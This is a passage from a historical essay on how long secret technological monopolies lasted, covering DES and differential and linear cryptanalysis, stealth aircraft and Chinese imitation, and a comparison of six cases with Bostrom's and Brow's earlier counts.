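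That comparison makes the attack look better than it is. An attacker can try keys on his own computers, but a machine that holds the secret key must encipher the chosen messages. At a million blocks a second, that would take about four and a half years. Coppersmith reasonably called the attack infeasible.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis well because of its tables. Biham and Shamir found that about a million pairs of messages would usually break a version with randomly filled tables. Changing a single entry in one of the real tables could reduce the number of pairs needed to about 140 billion.

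After the attack became public, researchers still had to learn how to defend against it. Several proposed tables whose difference counts were all equal, like the last row of the toy example, but a billion pairs would be enough to break DES if it used such tables. Each DES table shares some of its input bits with its neighbours, but the middle two are its own. With equal counts, a difference in those two bits could vanish inside one table, so the attacker would have to get past only that table instead of three. IBM's rules had prevented this in 1974.

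### The tables nobody would explain

The government published DES in full, but not the reasons for the numbers in its tables. In September 1976 the National Bureau of Standards, which was choosing the cipher, held a workshop to look for weaknesses. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, record that the 42 participants could see the tables were not random. IBM's designer agreed and told them that random entries would have been less secure. He said the team had worked out its design rules independently, but had agreed not to publish them because some matched classified ones.

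His statement, made at the time, is the best evidence that the NSA knew the method, or at least how to defend against it, before IBM did. Coppersmith wrote twenty years later. By Coppersmith's account, IBM decided after discussions with the NSA that explaining the rules would reveal the attack and so weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

Outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that only it could use. One workshop participant found no flaw in the tables, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. Most others accepted IBM's explanation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering with the design. It also found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

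The suspicion was reasonable, since a planted weakness would also have produced oddly structured tables that the designers refused to explain. Critics of the key length had a stronger case. Participants at the workshop guessed that a machine to try every key would cost $20 million to $200 million, which few organisations outside a large government could have paid. With strong tables and a short key, DES would have resisted mathematical attacks better than a search by an opponent who could afford such a machine. The NSA may have wanted that, but the Senate's summary does not say so.

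### Rediscovery and confession

The Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to break a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began work on the method the same year. Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES at a conference in 1989 without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, using it to break the same short version of FEAL with only 20 chosen messages.

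*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), a technical report dated 19 July 1990, describes an attack that broke eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but not for the full 16. That fits the designer's claim in 1976 that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut. Biham and Shamir extended the attack to all 16 rounds about two years later.

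Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the attack since 1974. They added a note to the preface saying that the IBM team had kept the secret for 18 years. Coppersmith refused to tell them whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew. His paper appeared in May 1994.

The exclusive period therefore lasted about 15 years if it ended with Shamir's demonstration, or 16 if it ended with the technical report. The secrecy lasted 19 years if it ended with the book, or 20 if it ended with Coppersmith's paper. All of these periods would be longer if the NSA found the method well before IBM. Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, reports that an Australian intelligence officer believed a former American government cryptographer had publicly dated the method to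 about 1965. Farquhar searched for the statement and could not find it, so the date is hearsay. The exclusive period might also be shorter, because another country's codebreakers could have found the method and kept it secret.

Nobody outside the agencies can tell how much the NSA gained. Many ciphers that civilians designed without knowing the attack were weak. Biham and Shamir could break eight-round FEAL with about 128 chosen messages, although its designers had described it as better than DES in several ways. It is unknown whether any government relied on a cipher that weak. The NSA has released its internal history of cryptanalysis up to 1987, but Schneier (2025) notes in *The NSA’s “Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)”* that it has many redactions.

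### The attack that DES was not built to resist

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric presented a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. It looks for a set of message, ciphertext and key bits whose sum is odd slightly more or less than half the time. These biases come from the DES tables. In the fifth table, one input bit equals the sum modulo 2 of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, when an unbiased table would give 32. The attacker can work out bits of the key by linking such biases through the rounds and counting over many messages.

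*Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) describes an attack that needed about 2⁴⁷ messages, as many as the differential attack. The attacker did not have to choose the messages, so an eavesdropper who knew the contents of enough ordinary traffic could use the method. An improved version needed only 2⁴³ messages. *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack* (Junod, 2001) reports 21 runs of the improved version, more than half of which took less work than 2³⁹ encryptions.

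IBM's rules required that no single output bit of a table be too close to a simple sum of its input bits. Coppersmith thought a stronger rule, covering combinations of output bits, would have helped, but did not recall the team having one. The bias in the fifth table involves all four output bits, so IBM's rule did not cover it. The designers therefore probably did not know about linear cryptanalysis in 1974.

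That is weak evidence of what the NSA knew. *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* (Dillinger, 2015) quotes Dave Howe, who suggested that the agency protected DES against the differential attack because IBM already knew it, and could have kept the linear attack to itself. This is speculation, and outsiders could not tell such secrecy from ignorance. Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA designed itself, offers better evidence. *On Reverse-Engineering S-Boxes with Hidden Design Criteria or Structure* (Biryukov and Perrin, 2015) found that Skipjack's substitution table resists linear approximation far better than chance would explain. The NSA therefore seems to have understood linear attacks by the time it designed Skipjack, but it could have learned about them after 1974.

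### Why rediscovery took so long

Few people outside government were studying cryptology in 1974. When the National Bureau of Standards invited proposals for a cipher in 1973, hardly anyone responded. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence still described public cryptology as very new. By contrast, researchers submitted 88 papers to a single conference in 1992 and presented 35 of them, according to *Recent Trends of Cryptologic Research from Eurocrypt′92* (1992). In March 1994 an article in the NSA's internal journal, *CRYPTOLOG 126* (1994), mentioned the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency.

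Discovery also sped up. Outsiders published nothing close to the method in the 14 years after IBM found it. Then den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir all reached at least part of it within about two years, although some may have picked up hints from the others. Matsui's attack followed three years later. But Matsui cites a 1985 paper in which Shamir had already studied the linear behaviour of the tables, so even with more researchers in the field, turning that observation into an attack took eight years.

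The small number of researchers cannot fully explain the delay, because public-key cryptography took only three years to rediscover, when there were even fewer. Diffie and Hellman had published that problem and asked others to solve it, whereas nobody outside IBM and the agencies knew to look for a general attack on block ciphers. The tables in DES were a clue, and by the end of 1976 Hellman's group at Stanford had worked out several of IBM's design rules from them, but not the attack the rules guarded against.

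IBM's success in strengthening DES probably also delayed the rediscovery of differential cryptanalysis. Most outsiders studied DES, which was one of the hardest ciphers to break this way. Biham and Shamir wrote that FEAL, a much weaker cipher, had prompted the first version of their attack.

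## Stealth aircraft, from secret prototypes to foreign rivals

Academics took fifteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, partly because they did not know it existed. Stealth aircraft were a much worse-kept secret. Soviet analysts knew by 1975 that the United States was working on them, two years before one flew, because American magazines such as *Aviation Week* had reported it. The American government announced the technology in 1980 and sent stealth aircraft to bomb Baghdad in 1991. Yet no other country put a stealth aircraft into service until China did in 2017, and some analysts doubt that the Chinese aircraft is comparable to the American ones.

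### The fourth-root law

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures the strength of its echo as the cross-sectional area of a metal ball that would return the same echo. The aircraft's actual size is a poor guide to its radar cross-section. A flat metal panel that faces the radar squarely can have a radar cross-section many times its own area, but almost none once it tilts away.

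Radio waves spread out as they travel, so the energy that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of its distance from the radar. The echo weakens in the same way on its return. The radar therefore receives an echo 16 times weaker from an aircraft twice as far away, and its detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section.

| Radar cross-section | Detection range |
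|---|---|
| Half as large | 84% of the original |
| 10 times smaller | 56% |
| 1,000 times smaller | 18%, or 5.6 times shorter |
| 10,000 times smaller | 10%, or 10 times shorter |

Small reductions in an aircraft's radar cross-section are almost worthless. Brow reports that most designers in the early 1970s therefore thought the problem unrewarding, and that even Air Force researchers doubted anyone could make the cross-section hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

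Soviet-made air defences had shot down many American aircraft over Vietnam and many Israeli ones in the 1973 war, which gave the Pentagon a strong motive to make its aircraft harder to detect. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) recounts that in 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the detection range of Soviet radars tenfold, which required aircraft with a radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Defenders who detect a fighter 200 kilometres away have about 13 minutes before it reaches them at 900 kilometres an hour, but only 80 seconds if they detect it at 20 kilometres. The shorter range also makes the area each radar covers 100 times smaller, which leaves wide gaps between stations.

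### Panels, edges and computers

Most of the reduction in radar reflection came from the aircraft's shape. A rounded fuselage nearly always has some part that faces the radar. In 1974 engineers at Skunk Works, the secret design division of the aircraft maker Lockheed, began designing an aircraft with flat, angled panels, a method they called faceting. Each panel works like a tilted mirror and reflects most of the wave away from the radar.

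Waves also scatter from the edges of the panels. This echo is weak, but it becomes important once the panels no longer reflect waves straight back. Coatings that turn radio energy into heat can absorb some of what remains. German designers had tried something similar during the Second World War, with a layer of carbon and sawdust between sheets of plywood.

The designers needed computers to predict an aircraft's radar echo. They could treat the aircraft as a collection of simple shapes, but solving the equations for all of them took an enormous number of calculations. Lockheed and its competitor Northrop had each built a library of programs for this. The aircraft also needed computers to stay in the air, because a shape that scatters radar well is often unstable, and a pilot cannot make corrections quickly enough.

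Part of the theory behind stealth came from the Soviet Union. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute, worked out how to calculate the way radar waves scatter from edges, and he published his method openly. The US Air Force had his book translated in 1971. Brow writes that the translation was central to Lockheed's bid for the first stealth contract, while Westwick thinks Northrop made more use of it. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, suggests that both could be right, because Northrop's engineers started from the translations and the Air Force then made their unclassified work available to Lockheed.

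Ufimtsev's institute also tried applying the theory to aircraft, but the Soviet military was not interested. The Soviet Union had the theory before the Americans did, but it chose to spend its money on radars and missiles instead.

### What the public knew, and when

The early stealth studies had little or no secrecy. In 1976 or 1977 (accounts differ), the Pentagon made the work a special access programme, its highest level of protection, which restricted knowledge of it to people with a specific need. Only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes.

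| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1976 | Lockheed wins the contract for a prototype, Have Blue |
| December 1977 | Have Blue flies |
| August 1980 | Defence secretary Harold Brown announces that the United States has stealth technology |
| 1981 | The F-117, a small attack aircraft based on Have Blue, flies |
| 1983 | The F-117 enters service |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledges the F-117, and Northrop shows its B-2 bomber |
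| December 1989 | F-117s bomb targets in Panama |
| January 1991 | F-117s attack Baghdad |
| March 1999 | Serbian forces shoot down an F-117 |
| 2005 | The F-22, a stealth fighter, enters service |
| January 2010 | The Russian T-50, later called the Su-57, flies |
| January 2011 | The Chinese J-20 flies |
| 2017 | The J-20 enters service |
| December 2020 | The Su-57 enters service |

The secrecy period lasted two years and eight months if measured from Have Blue's first flight to Harold Brown's announcement, or almost eleven years if measured to the Pentagon's acknowledgment of the F-117. The shorter figure fits the definition better, because the public knew from 1980 that the capability existed. The public still did not know how well it worked or that the Air Force already had it in service. The United States did not tell even Britain about the F-117 until late 1985.

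Details mattered more than usual for stealth because foreign engineers had good reason to think it was not worth the trouble. A Lockheed engineer quoted by Brow said that secrecy also served "to deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved". The 1980 announcement revealed that the problem had been solved, but not how much the Americans had reduced the radar cross-section. Published guesses for the B-2 ranged from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. The CIA saw some advantage in such stories, since Soviet analysts had to work out which were true.

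The government also had reasons to reveal its stealth aircraft. Ronald Reagan's science adviser remarked that "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning that a weapon can't deter enemies who don't know it exists. Secrecy also added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2.

### When did the monopoly end?

How long the monopoly lasted depends on which foreign aircraft ended it. Have Blue first flew 32 years before the T-50 and 33 years before the J-20. The F-117 entered service about 34 years before the J-20.

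The T-50 is a doubtful end point for the American stealth monopoly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here Comes Adversary Stealth* pointed out that its engine fan blades, which reflect radar strongly, were partly visible from the front, and that its exhausts showed little sign of stealth design. The J-20 is therefore a better end point, though analysts disagree about it too. *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a fighter believed to meet the accepted definition of the fifth generation, which combines stealth with supersonic cruising and advanced sensors. According to Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), its radar cross-section may be no smaller than that of the Super Hornet, an American fighter not considered a stealth aircraft.

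National Security Journal's *China Has 300 J-20 Stealth Fighters in Service* claims that the J-20's radar cross-section is 100 times as large as the F-22's. If so, a radar could detect it from about three times as far away. These figures are outsiders' estimates, since neither government publishes measurements. To end the American monopoly, the J-20 only has to match the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft in service, rather than the F-22. It may well do so, but if it does not, the monopoly has lasted 43 years and continues.

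American officials were too optimistic about how long they would stay ahead, as they had been about the atomic bomb. The Heritage Foundation quotes a speech in which Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew on 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and was in service by 2017.

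### Few countries tried

For much of those 34 years no other country was seriously competing. In 1984 American intelligence was confident that any Soviet stealth programme was at a very early stage and would probably not produce aircraft before the 1990s. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia, with a much smaller economy, began work on the T-50 only in 2002.

The University of California research institute IGCC (2011) judged that Britain, France and Sweden might have had the technical ability to build stealth aircraft. The three countries decided against it because of the huge costs, uncertain sales and the money already spent on conventional fighters. As American allies, they also had less to fear from the F-117 than Moscow did.

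That left China, which began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, or in the early 2000s by Brow's account, and took about 15 to 20 years to get the J-20 into service. That development time is a better measure of how hard stealth is to copy than the full 34 years, at least for a country whose aircraft industry started well behind.

### Why blueprints were not enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli give the best-known explanation for China's slow progress. They argue that imitation saves time and money only if the imitator already has the laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers to use what it learns, and if the knowledge spreads easily between countries. They think both conditions held around 1900 but that neither holds for a modern fighter.

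Their evidence for the first condition mostly concerns precision. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the low radar return. The absorbing materials were just as demanding. Westwick reports that many of them changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, which led a Lockheed manager to compare them to living things. Both companies kept designers and production workers in the same building so that the workers could tell the designers which parts were impossible to make.

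The Soviet Union had a similar problem with submarines. A spy ring run by the American sailor John Walker helped it learn how the US Navy made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

The second condition concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. For a modern weapon, this knowledge is also spread across a large organisation. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a much later American stealth attack aircraft. A defector could explain only a small part of a project that size. Software also makes modern stealth aircraft harder to copy, since the F-22 runs on 1.7 million lines of code and the F-35 on 5.6 million.

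Countries can even lose this kind of knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion, equal to a quarter of the cost of buying another 194 aircraft. This is weaker evidence than Fogbank, because much of that money could be for replacing tools and suppliers instead of recovering lost skills.

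Gilli and Gilli compare China's J-20 stealth fighter with HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete in 1906. Germany matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, although it had less experience of building warships and little access to British designs. China had far more access to American designs, but after twenty years the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22. Its biggest weakness was its engines. China spent about $22 billion developing its own engines between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three of the four J-20s that performed at an air show in 2018 had Russian engines.

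Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objected to the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The Dreadnought combined technologies that other navies already had, whereas stealth came out of advanced research. He thinks precision-guided weapons would be a fairer test, and China has mastered those much better. He also argued, as the Gillis acknowledge in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that China is behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. This is a strong objection, because a country that started from 1950s Soviet designs and now ranks second in the world's hardest aircraft technology has imitated fairly well.

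Another difficulty is that China has kept improving. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a congressional commission that manufacturing was no longer what held China back. Cliff (2021), in *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology*, reports that the Chinese J-10 entered service 27 years after the comparable American F-16, but the J-20 followed the F-22 by only 12 years. Since the Gillis wrote, China has built more than 300 J-20s, replaced the Russian engines with Chinese ones and, according to National Security Journal, fitted the long-delayed engine planned for the aircraft from the start.

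The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply by copying, not that it would fail. The record since 2019 is compatible with that, though it suggests they were too pessimistic about China's engines. Their case that complex weapons have become harder to copy still relies heavily on one country and one aircraft.

### What espionage saved

China had plenty of stolen data. Gilli and Gilli report that hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained the F-117 that crashed in Serbia and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies.

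Two people went to prison in the United States for helping China acquire military technology. Noshir Gowadia, a former Northrop engineer who had worked on the B-2's engine system, designed an exhaust nozzle to make a Chinese cruise missile harder to detect. A court in Hawaii convicted him in 2010. Because his case concerned a missile, it is weak evidence about how China developed the J-20 stealth fighter. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft, including the C-17 transport and several fighters.

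The stolen data does not seem to have saved much time. The F-22 took about twenty years from the start of the project to entry into service, and the J-20 took about as long by the Gillis' dates. If Brow is right that China started in the early 2000s, the J-20 took perhaps five years less. The Gillis put the saving per aircraft at 14 to 20%, but the prices they quote ($100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply a saving of 16 to 30%.

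The J-20 first flew in January 2011, so its designers had probably settled its basic shape before the later data thefts. Stolen data could still have helped them with coatings, electronics and testing.

But comparing China with the United States probably understates how much espionage helped. China's aircraft industry was much weaker than America's when it started, and without stolen designs it might have needed thirty years instead of twenty. Nobody can measure the time saved, and estimates of how much time Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviet bomb programme have the same problem. Even with espionage, China still had to spend two decades building an aircraft industry.

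### Finding a stealth aircraft

A rival that cannot build stealth aircraft can try to detect them with radars that use longer radio waves. A tilted panel deflects a wave cleanly only if it is much larger than the wavelength. The radars that guide missiles use waves a few centimetres long, but some early-warning radars use waves of a metre or more, about the size of a fighter's tail fins. Parts of that size scatter some of the wave back, and thin coatings absorb little of it. Such radars give only a rough position, so they cannot guide a missile by themselves, but they can direct a more precise radar to the right area.

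Another way to detect stealth aircraft is to connect many sensors. A stealth aircraft mostly deflects radar waves away from their source, so a receiver elsewhere may pick up an echo that one at the source would miss. A network can also combine faint signals that a single radar would filter out as noise, or add infrared sensors that detect the heat of the engines.

Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in March 1999 without an advanced network. Brow says the generally accepted explanation is that another sensor directed the missile crew to the aircraft, and that American planners had sent F-117s along the same routes for days. The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later described using an old Soviet long-wavelength radar, switching on his missile-guidance radar for only seconds at a time, and moving his equipment often to keep NATO from bombing it.

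The F-117 was one of only two aircraft NATO lost in a campaign of 78 days and more than 10,000 strike sorties. The shootdown showed that a skilled crew could bring down an F-117 when the Americans were careless, but it did not provide a general way to defeat stealth. Better radars posed a steadier threat. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis themselves accept that progress in radar and signal processing has eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft.

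The Americans had expected this. In 1981 an exercise simulating new Soviet air defences persuaded the B-2's designers that it had to be able to fly low as well as high, so they changed the shape of its wing. China now works on both stealth aircraft and ways to counter them, according to the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. The institute thinks Chinese analysts give too much weight to equipment and underestimate how well American crews adapt.

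Brow estimates that stealth gave the United States a general advantage for nearly twenty years, from the mid-1980s until 2002, by which time he judges that Chinese and Russian defences had ended it. His start date comes before stealth had been of any use in combat, and his end date is debatable, but the estimate is reasonable for an advantage over major powers. The advantage lasted longer against weaker countries. F-117s flew 2% of the attack sorties in the Gulf War and struck nearly 40% of the strategic targets, and none was lost. The United States later used stealth aircraft over Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya.

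Brow adds that the United States never tried the aircraft against the Soviet defences it had designed them to beat, so the advantage over its main rival is speculative. Iraq's defences in 1991 were strong by most countries' standards but much thinner than those around Moscow. The best evidence of any effect on Moscow is a 1987 claim by Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, that the ability of American aircraft to get through had forced the Soviet Union to spend more than $120 billion on air defence. That figure covers spending against bombers of every kind, and he had an interest in making it sound large.

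## How the durations compare and what ended each monopoly

The shortest of the six monopolies lasted a little over three years and the longest about 34. The table gives two durations where two starting points are defensible.

| Case | Start | Exclusive period | Secrecy period | What ended the exclusive period | Was a rival trying to do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | 4 years 6 weeks | 3 weeks | A Soviet crash programme, with help from spies | Yes, in earnest from August 1945 |
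| Reading Enigma | Turn of 1932–33 (Poland) or January 1940 (Britain) | A little over 12 years, or 5 years 4 months | About 42 or 34 years | Germany surrendered | No known rival |
| Venona | 1946 | 34 years | 49 years | The codebreakers ran out of telegrams they could read | No known rival |
| Public-key cryptography | November 1973 | 3 years 4½ months | 24 years | Rediscovery at MIT | Yes, a few academics |
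| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 15 to 16 years | 19 to 20 years | Rediscovery by academics | Hardly anyone before 1988 |
| Stealth aircraft | December 1977 | 33 years | 2 years 8 months | China flew its own | No serious attempt before the late 1990s |

The Enigma and Venona figures are lower limits. As far as anyone knows, no outsider ever matched either achievement, so each count ends when the codebreaking lost its purpose. Statisticians call such figures censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. The stealth figure would also be a lower limit if the Chinese J-20 turned out to be easier to detect than the F-117.

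How long a capability stayed secret is almost no help in guessing how long it stayed exclusive. In all four cases that involved codes and ciphers, the capability was still secret when the monopoly ended, but in both cases that involved weapons, the monopoly continued after the secret was out. A government can read other people's messages for decades without their noticing. It can't hide an atomic explosion over a city, but its rivals still have to build the plants needed to make a bomb of their own.

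### What ended them

Four of the monopolies ended when rivals did the work themselves, and the other two ended when the target was lost. Spying alone did not end any of them. Soviet agents told Moscow about the bomb, Ultra and Venona, and hackers took stealth designs for China, but only the bomb has a common estimate of the time saved. If that estimate of one to two years is right, spying shortened the bomb monopoly by a fifth to a third. The spies who reported on Ultra and Venona warned Moscow about Western codebreaking but did not give it a comparable capability.

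*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), written for the research group AI Impacts, lists three ways a closely held innovation gets out: someone leaks it, a spy takes it, or the holder sells it or uses it in a way that makes it easy to copy. The list omits independent rediscovery, which ended two of the six monopolies without anything getting out.

Countermeasures did not end any of the exclusive periods, but Chinese and Russian air defences probably ended the useful period of stealth against major powers years before the J-20 entered service. Voluntary disclosure ended only secrecy periods, such as those of Venona and GCHQ's method. These cases suggest that guarding documents can delay a rival who is already at work but cannot stop someone from finding the answer independently.

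### Earlier counts

Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a table of past technology races. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the chapter, reports that the leading projects in some of his examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Ord's smaller table, based on Bostrom's, lists dates for three technologies in five countries. Subtracting the American dates gives each country's lag behind the United States in years.

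| Technology | First American date | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1 or 3 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1 | 9 | 26 | 12 |

The Soviet Union tested a fusion bomb nine months after the United States if the disputed test of August 1953 counts, or three years after if only the 1955 test does. Brow uses the 1953 test, but three years is the better figure because a monopoly ends only when a rival reaches an equivalent stage.

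The missile lag is even less certain. In October 1957, two years before the American date in the table, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union was arguably first to fly such a missile and behind only in putting one into service. Britain bought its missiles from the United States, so its nine-year lag is the time it took to acquire them.

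A monopoly ends when the fastest rival succeeds, so its length can depend on a single country. Without a Soviet programme, the American fission monopoly would have lasted seven years, until Britain's test in 1952. The long French and Chinese lags include years in which those countries were not trying, so they overstate how long the work took. China went from its first fission bomb to its first fusion bomb in three years, while the United States, which went first, took seven.

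The Soviet lags of one to four years are much shorter than most of the exclusive periods in the six cases. This is mainly because Bostrom chose races for three weapons that both superpowers badly wanted, whereas nobody was racing to read the Venona messages.

In a reply to Bostrom included in KatjaGrace's guide, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide, or stay within one country or coalition during a war. He reasoned that a small group with a technological lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it. GCHQ's experience fits this well, and Ultra stayed within a wartime coalition. Stealth is an exception, since one country kept it for three decades, mostly in peacetime. Christiano's reasoning assumes that the rest of the world is working on the same technology, which was not true of stealth for most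 of that period.

### Brow's four variables

Brow compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth, and estimated that the advantage lasted about nine months, under five years and nearly twenty years respectively. He was measuring military advantage, which is closer to the useful period than to the exclusive one. He examined four variables in each case:

- political context, meaning the rivalries between states at the time
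- scientific and industrial capacity, including money and raw materials
- security, meaning how well a country protected its work from rivals
- systemic integration, meaning how well a country fitted the technology into its strategy and organisation

He ranked integration first and an unstable political context second. He ranked capacity lower because a country needs it to compete at all. He also ranked security low, arguing that it "can provide only a slightly increased duration" because rivals will spy and will look for a counter once they have seen the technology in use.

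Radar is his best evidence for integration, since Britain gained the advantage even though its sets were bulkier, less accurate and harder to move than the German ones. Secrecy also helped Britain by keeping knowledge of radar from people who did not work on it, especially those the enemy might capture. In July 1940 the head of Luftwaffe intelligence surveyed British air power without mentioning the radar stations.

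The Germans also misjudged the British stations, which used a wavelength of 12 metres. The general in charge of the German search did not believe anyone would use that wavelength for radar, because Germany had long since moved to much shorter ones.

Brow's case studies contradict his ranking of security near the bottom of the variables that affect how long a monopoly lasts. He concludes that secrecy lengthened the British advantage in radar, that Soviet spies considerably shortened the time the Soviet Union needed to build an atomic bomb, and that secrecy guaranteed the American advantage in stealth until 1991.

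His argument about the bomb is better. In September 1945 scientists at Los Alamos stated that the bomb had required no new fundamental principles and that other countries could probably build one within a few years. Security could not have preserved the monopoly for long, but spies still removed a good part of the time it might have added.

Integration does more to explain how much a country gains from a technology than how soon others acquire it. Brow himself found integration unimportant for atomic weapons. GCHQ never integrated its public-key method into anything, but that did not affect when MIT found the same method.

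He also reaches two different conclusions about capacity. He ranks it low, but then writes that the length of an advantage depends primarily on whether an adversary can match the technology, which is largely a question of capacity. Part of the problem is his measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a country's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, total population and urban population.

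By this index, the United States had 38% of world capability at the end of the war and the Soviet Union had 12% in 1946, yet the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb in four years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union scored 16 to 17%, above the United States at 12 to 13%, but it never flew a stealth aircraft. An index built on steel and population poorly measures the skills that either technology needed.

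Some of his durations are also doubtful. He gives nine months for radar, taking that as the length of the Battle of Britain, but British histories usually date the battle from July to October 1940. His figure for atomic weapons is probably too short, because he ends the nuclear advantage with the Soviet test of 1949, and the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable bombs more than two years later.

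### Waiting for a rival

An exclusive period consists of the wait until a capable outsider makes a serious attempt, plus the time that attempt takes. The four cases in which an outsider succeeded divide roughly as follows.

| Case | Wait before a serious attempt | Length of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 5 weeks, until Stalin's decree of August 1945 | 4 years |
| Public-key cryptography | 2 years 7 months, until Diffie and Hellman's paper of June 1976 | 10 months |
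| Differential cryptanalysis | About 14 years, until Biham and Shamir began in 1988 | 1 to 2 years |
| Stealth aircraft | 20 to 25 years, until China began its fighter | 8 to 13 years, to the first flight |

The Modern War Institute claims that physical requirements, more than missing ideas, slowed rivals down in the past. This holds for the time rivals took once they started work. The two mathematical methods took outsiders two years or less, and the two weapons took four years or more. But the claim fails for the whole exclusive period. Differential cryptanalysis needed no factory, yet it stayed exclusive almost four times as long as the atomic bomb, and most of that time passed before outsiders started work on it.

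When each attempt began is partly a matter of judgement, and the table includes only attempts that succeeded. If the Stanford group's 1976 study of the DES tables counts as the start of a serious attempt, outsiders needed about 13 years to find differential cryptanalysis, and the gap between monopolies based on ideas and those based on factories mostly disappears.

The American monopoly on the bomb was short mainly because the Soviet Union was a motivated rival of similar strength. The Soviet Union also had a motive to build stealth aircraft, but it chose to invest in air defence instead. In the codebreaking cases, Germany and the Soviet Union had no reason to copy the ability to read their own messages, so their only useful response was to change their ciphers.

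Visible use of a technology can also prompt rivals to start developing their own. Brow borrows the term "demonstration point" from the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the moment when an innovation first proves itself in public. Hiroshima was the demonstration point for the bomb, and Stalin's decree followed two weeks later. Brow chooses the 1991 Gulf War as the demonstration point for stealth. The war changed the Chinese view that an air force exists mainly for defence, but China did not begin its stealth fighter until several years later.

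Horowitz's theory may explain the difference. He argues that countries adopt a military innovation sooner when it costs less and requires less reorganisation. Atomic weapons were extremely expensive, but a state could add them without rebuilding its armed forces. A stealth programme was expensive too, and China's aircraft industry was far behind. Cost and visible use do not explain the mathematical cases, because outsiders needed little money and had not seen anyone use the methods.

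The best predictor of a short monopoly in these cases is a capable outsider who already wants the same result and knows to look for it. The number of outsiders in the field matters less, as a handful of academics showed when they quickly rediscovered public-key cryptography.

### Which monopolies are missing

A historian compiling this list in 1973 would have known only about the atomic bomb, unless he had read the 1967 Polish-language book on Enigma. The other five cases were still secret or had not yet begun. From the bomb alone, he might have concluded that secret monopolies last four years.

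Monopolies that governments still hide are missing from today's list in the same way. Their absence makes secrecy periods look shorter than they are. It probably does the same to exclusive periods, but the effect may be small because others can rediscover a method while its first inventor is still hiding it. The GCHQ method, for example, was the last of the six to become public but had the shortest exclusive period.

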